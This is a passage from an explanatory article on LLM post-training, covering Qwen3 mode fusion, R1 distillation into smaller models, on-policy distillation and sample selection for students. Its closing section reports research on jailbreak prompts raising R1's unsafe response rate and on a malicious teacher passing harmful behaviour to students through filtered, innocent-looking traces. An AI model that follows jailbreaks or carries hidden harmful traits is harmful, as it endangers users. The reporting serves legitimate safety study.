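Tencent says it started over because further training of the RL model would carry over its "narrow end-of-RL distribution". This is plausible, since RL tends to make a model's responses less varied. But the traces come from the same narrow model, so starting over can only help with problems that the traces don't pass on, such as damage to abilities that the RL data never exercised. Tencent doesn't compare the two starting points in its account of this stage.

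Alibaba made the opposite choice for the larger Qwen3 models. Their training has four stages:

1. A cold start on reasoning traces from QwQ-32B.
2. GRPO on 3,995 problems with verifiers.
3. SFT that adds a non-thinking mode, in which the model answers without a reasoning trace.
4. RL on more than 20 kinds of general task.

The third stage, which Alibaba calls thinking mode fusion, continues training the RL model. To make the thinking data, Alibaba had that model answer the cold-start queries again and kept the responses that passed its checks. The non-thinking data covers many tasks, including coding, translation, creative writing and role-playing. A flag in the user's message selects the mode, and non-thinking examples have an empty thinking block in place of a trace. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* reports that if the user cuts the thinking short, the model can answer from its reasoning so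 far, although Alibaba never trained it to do this.

Alibaba included the model's own traces so that the new SFT wouldn't damage its reasoning. The link with RL helps explain why this could work. If the filter rejected nothing, the average gradient from the model's own responses would be zero at the start, so the traces would not move the model in any particular direction. Once the non-thinking examples began to change how the model reasons, training on the traces would move it back toward its original reasoning. The filter adds a mild push toward correct responses.

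It worked fairly well. The scores below are for Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on.

| Benchmark | What it tests | After reasoning RL | After mode fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming contests | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval | Following format instructions | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
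| CounterFactQA | Spotting false premises | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse | Calling external tools | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

Mode fusion improved instruction following and general tasks but slightly lowered scores in mathematics and programming. The drop on AIME equals about half a problem. Alibaba suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skills, and it accepted this to make the model more versatile. The scores fell further during the general RL stage, so SFT isn't solely responsible. Mode switching was also imperfect after SFT alone. The model scored 88.7 on a test with flags scattered through a conversation, and general RL raised the score to 98.9.

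R1's SFT round had a similar effect on instruction following, raising IF-Eval from 72.0 to 78.1. It also raised the AIME score, which fell slightly for Qwen3. This difference can't be attributed to the restart, because Dev2 was weaker at mathematics than Qwen3's RL model and had more room to improve, and because DeepSeek added new kinds of reasoning problems while Alibaba reused its cold-start queries. Neither company reports a run from the other starting point. Continuing from the RL model does have a practical advantage, since the traces only have to maintain an ability the model already has instead of building it after a restart.

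### Merging specialists

Rejection sampling can also combine the skills of several models in one. For DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and code, sampled responses from them, and used the selected responses as SFT data for the final model. Because it trains on their responses, the final model can learn from all the experts without sharing their parameters.

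The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou that predicts which videos, products, advertisements or live streams a user will choose next. When the developers ran RL on all four domains together, the model did worse with thinking than without it. When they ran RL on one domain at a time, thinking helped. They therefore trained four specialists with GRPO, removed low-quality reasoning, and kept the traces that led to an item the user had actually chosen. They then used these traces to further train the model that the mixed RL run had produced.

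The merged model was often no better than the mixed RL model at getting its first recommendation right, and in some domains it was worse. Its advantage appeared when it could make more recommendations, up to 64, and generally grew with the number. The developers attribute this to RL concentrating the model on a few confident choices, while fine-tuning on varied successes broadens them. This fits the example of methods A and B, where SFT preserves the generator's mixture and RL tends to favor the leading method. Training only on successes can't be the whole reason, because Xiong and colleagues saw variety fall quickly when they trained only on successes from fresh samples. The use of a fixed dataset from four different specialists probably matters more.

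OneReason's developers also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own responses and the specialists score them token by token. Their sources for using this method with several teachers include a 2026 DeepSeek report. The student improved in all four domains and matched or slightly exceeded the specialists for up to 16 recommendations, though a gap remained beyond that. The developers repeated the distillation with students that had been trained with SFT alone, with SFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or with mixed RL, and all three ended up near the specialists' level. A round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning before on-policy distillation may therefore add little, at least when the student already has basic skills in every domain.

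## Passing reasoning to smaller models

The 800,000 examples are ordinary text, so DeepSeek could use them to train other companies' models as well as its own. It fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

### The R1 distilled models

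DeepSeek trained each student with SFT alone for two to three epochs. It expected RL to improve the students substantially, but left RL out to show the effect of distillation by itself. The table gives pass@1 scores for the six students and for Dev3, the 671-billion-parameter checkpoint that DeepSeek trained on the same examples.

| Model before training | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
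|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (Dev3) | 671 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 |

The 32-billion-parameter student comes within 5.5 points of Dev3 on AIME with about a twentieth of the parameters, but it is further behind on science and code. The smallest student's results are more uneven. It beats GPT-4o, OpenAI's general chat model from 2024, on AIME (28.9 against 9.3) but is well behind it on GPQA Diamond (33.8 against 49.9) and LiveCodeBench (16.9 against 32.9). Competition mathematics may be the easiest of the three to pass to a smaller model because it depends more on method than on stored facts. It also made up the largest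 share of the training examples.

*DeepSeek-R1* is inconsistent about which model was the teacher. Its section on distillation describes the 800,000 examples as generated with DeepSeek-R1. According to the appendix it cites for details, the reasoning examples came from Dev2, the checkpoint after the first RL stage, and much of the rest came from DeepSeek-V3's data. The appendix is probably right, since the finished R1 didn't exist when DeepSeek made the examples for Dev3. The alternative is that DeepSeek generated a second dataset of the same size without describing it.

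If Dev2 was the teacher, the students' training data included nothing that R1 learned in its final round of RL, and it is fairer to compare the students with Dev2 than with R1. The 32-billion-parameter student scores 7.2 points below R1 on AIME, but only 1.4 below Dev2.

### Distillation against RL

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could reach the same level through its own RL. It trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, sampling 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step, or over five million responses in total. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6 for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B. The distilled model also scored higher on LiveCodeBench (57.2 against 40.2) and GPQA Diamond (62.1 against 55.0).

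A likely reason is that a weaker model rarely solves the hard problems it most needs to learn from. If its pass rate on a problem is 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 responses contain no correct answer (0.99¹⁶) and provide no training signal for GRPO. Distillation instead trains the weaker model on a full worked solution to the same problem from a much larger model.

In DeepSeek's early experiments, RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models became repetitive as their responses grew longer. But RL can sometimes improve small models. After DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B with RL for about 10,000 steps, it scored 22.3 on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

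The comparison leaves out the compute for the teacher's RL, which took most of the project's GPU-hours. A developer who already has the traces can ignore this, and distillation is clearly the better choice. A developer who would have to train the teacher first needs to distill into enough students to justify that compute. Someone also has to train the strongest model without a stronger teacher, and DeepSeek expects further advances to need better base models and larger-scale RL.

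DeepSeek also compared distillation and RL as alternatives, although a developer can do one after the other. It did run RL on its distilled 7-billion-parameter model, but to test the language-consistency reward. In *DeepScaleR*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest R1 student further with RL on mathematics problems, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 28.8 to 43.1. Distillation had therefore left a lot of room for improvement, at least in mathematics and at that size.

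### Learning from the student's own mistakes

A student model trained on fixed samples practices continuing only the teacher's text, but when it answers a new problem, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose it is computing 17 × 24 and writes that 17 × 4 is 58. If the teacher never makes this error, none of the teacher's traces show how to notice the error and recover. In a trace of several thousand tokens, the student has many chances to reach a state its training data didn't cover.

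On-policy distillation, which OneReason's developers used to merge their specialists, addresses this by having the student write the response. The teacher then reads it and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. A common version of the method minimizes

E [ Σₜ KL( π_S(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_T(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ],

where π_S is the student, π_T is the teacher, and the average E is over prompts x and responses y sampled from the student. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge.

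In the multiplication example, a good teacher gives "68" a high probability at the point where the student wrote "58", so training corrects that specific token. RL would give the whole response a reward of 0, without indicating where it went wrong. The teacher's probabilities after the mistake are also useful, since they may favor going back to check.

Alibaba used this method for the smaller Qwen3 models, which have between 0.6 and 30 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, it needed about a tenth of the GPU-hours of the four-stage training that the larger models received. It has two phases:

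1. Off-policy distillation, which is SFT on teachers' responses, both with and without thinking. This gives the student basic reasoning skills and the ability to switch modes.
2. On-policy distillation, in which the student responds in either mode and learns to match the token probabilities of Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Alibaba compared the second phase against RL on Qwen3-8B, using only mathematics and code prompts. Both runs started from the same student, which had already completed the first phase.

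| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Followed by RL | 67.6 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

RL improved the distilled student by 12.6 points on AIME, similar to the gain in *DeepScaleR*. On-policy distillation improved it by 19.4 points with a tenth of the compute, though the GPU-hours again exclude training the teacher.

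Alibaba also measured what share of AIME problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. This stayed at 90.0% after RL and rose to 93.3% after on-policy distillation. The rise is only one problem out of 30, so it's weak evidence. Still, it would make sense for a teacher to pass on solutions that the student couldn't find alone, while RL mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, as in Chaudhry's experiment.

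On-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher, so there is little reason to expect the student to become much better than the teacher. RL has no such target. On-policy distillation also requires the teacher's token probabilities, and the simple form above works only if both models split text into tokens the same way. Qwen and Llama models use different vocabularies from DeepSeek's. Training on the teacher's text avoids this mismatch, which is one reason so many developers could build on R1's outputs.

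A developer can also use the teacher's probabilities without having the student write anything. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models from Mistral AI, including reasoning models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Ordinary SFT on reasoning traces made the 3-billion-parameter model brittle and too wordy, and it repeated itself and sometimes never stopped. Mistral then trained it to match the token probabilities of a larger reasoning model, Magistral Small 1.2, which made it less wordy and made the RL that followed more stable.

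Mistral appears to have trained the student on the teacher's token probabilities for its existing SFT examples, so the improvement probably came from the extra information in those probabilities. With ordinary SFT, the student learns only which token appears in the example. If the teacher was 60% likely to continue checking and 40% likely to finish, one sampled trace shows only one of these choices, while the probabilities show both. A large student may work out the proportions from many examples, but a small one could find this harder.

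### Which correct samples suit a student

Most student models still learn from fixed samples, and developers have to decide how many correct responses to use for each question. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which trains models to reason about images as well as text, increased the number of verified answers per question from one to eight. The student's average score rose from 50.5 to 55.2. Different solutions to the same question can show the student different methods, but a larger dataset also usually means more training steps, which could explain part of the gain.

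Training a student on more correct solutions per problem doesn't always help. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) trained five small students on a 4-billion-parameter teacher's solutions to the same mathematics problems. One set had a single correct response for each of 8,739 problems, and the other had all 57,380 correct responses. For four of the students, the two sets gave MATH-500 scores within 1.3 points of each other, but Google's Gemma-2-2B, by far the weakest student, scored 18.0 with one response per problem and 23.2 with all of them. A student that starts with little ability may need more repetition. The teacher was fairly small and its solutions fairly short, so they may have been less varied than those in *OpenMMReasoner*.

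Tiwari and colleagues mainly asked whether a developer needs to generate new samples. During RL, the teacher generates many responses to each prompt, and the verifier scores them. Developers usually discard these responses and sample again from the finished teacher.

Picking a random correct saved response for each prompt worked worse than generating new ones. Averaged over students and benchmarks, scores were 1.95 points lower in mathematics and 4.44 points lower in Python coding. Many of the saved responses come from early in the teacher's training, before its responses had improved, and a correctness check doesn't remove those that are correct but otherwise bad. In one coding task, the random pick contained a correct function followed by thousands of tokens of unrelated text about Android permissions. It passed because the verifier ran only the code block, but SFT would train the student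 on all 6,945 tokens. Another correct response from the same group was 114 tokens long.

To choose better, Tiwari and colleagues used the probabilities that the teacher had assigned to its own responses, which the RL software had already recorded. For each prompt, they kept the correct response with the highest average log-probability per token. They had found that responses that are likely under the teacher also tend to be likely under the student, and a student should learn more easily from text similar to what it might generate itself.

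They then trained the students in two steps, first with SFT on the prompts that the teacher had always solved, and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the other. Each pair had a correct and an incorrect response to a prompt that the teacher had solved only some of the time. The students scored 0.37 points lower in mathematics and 0.89 points higher in coding than those trained on new samples, differences small enough to be noise.

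The SFT step mattered most for the weakest student. With DPO alone, Gemma-2-2B scored 4.3 on MATH-500, barely above its starting score of 3.8. With SFT first, it reached 17.1, still well below the 23.2 it got from new samples. DPO seems to need a student that already gives the correct responses a reasonable probability.

Choosing by probability can also favor repetitive responses, because once a model starts repeating a word, each repetition becomes very likely and raises the average for the whole response. In coding, this rule picked 34 responses that ran to the 8,192-token limit, compared with 14 for random choice. One was a correct program followed by the word "assistant" over and over. A simple filter for length or repetition would catch most of these.

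The teachers had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, and each result comes from a single training run, so it's unclear whether the method would work as well with a teacher the size of R1. The method would also have saved DeepSeek little compute, since creating the SFT data used only a small share of it.

### What else the student picks up

SFT trains a student on everything in the examples, whether or not the developer wanted to pass it on. For instance, the 800,000 examples include questions about the model's own identity, so the Qwen and Llama students presumably learned to describe themselves as DeepSeek's model.

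Safety is a more serious concern. DeepSeek tested the finished R1 on 1,120 questions about harmful or sensitive subjects, without the external filter it uses in its own service. R1 gave unsafe responses to 25.2%, compared with 17.6% for V3. When DeepSeek added jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training, the rates rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. These were R1's results even after a final RL stage that included a reward for harmlessness. The students had no RL, and if their traces came from Dev2, their teacher hadn't had that final stage either.

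Five of the six students started as base models, so they had little safety training to lose. Meta had already trained the sixth, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) compared this model with its R1-distilled version and found the distilled version less safe on almost all of the paper's tests. Fine-tuning on data with few refusals can weaken a model's existing safety training regardless of who wrote the data, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the student learned unsafe behavior from the teacher.

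A student model can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy chose owls more than 60% of the time when asked for its favorite animal, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

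Another of their experiments is much closer to rejection sampling. The teacher, a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, wrote reasoning traces for grade-school math problems. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and no visible sign of bad intent. Students trained on these traces still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more often than students of an ordinary teacher.

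The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers explain mathematically why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start with parameters θ, and further training moves the teacher by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher's parameters, or at least not away from them, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. If the student starts from different parameters, its derivatives no longer match the teacher's and the argument fails.

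The argument covers one small step of matching the teacher's outputs directly, while SFT takes thousands of steps on sampled text, so the experiments are stronger evidence. They suggest that hidden traits are a smaller risk for R1's Qwen and Llama students, which don't share a starting point with their teacher, than for R1 itself. Dev2, V3 and Dev3 all started from V3-Base, and Dev3 was trained on text from the other two, so it may have picked up more of their behavior than a reader could find in the examples. DeepSeek doesn't report a test for this. One could test it by giving a copy of Dev2 a harmless, easily measured preference, having it write mathematics traces, and checking whether training on them passes the preference to V3-Base but not to Qwen2.5-32B.
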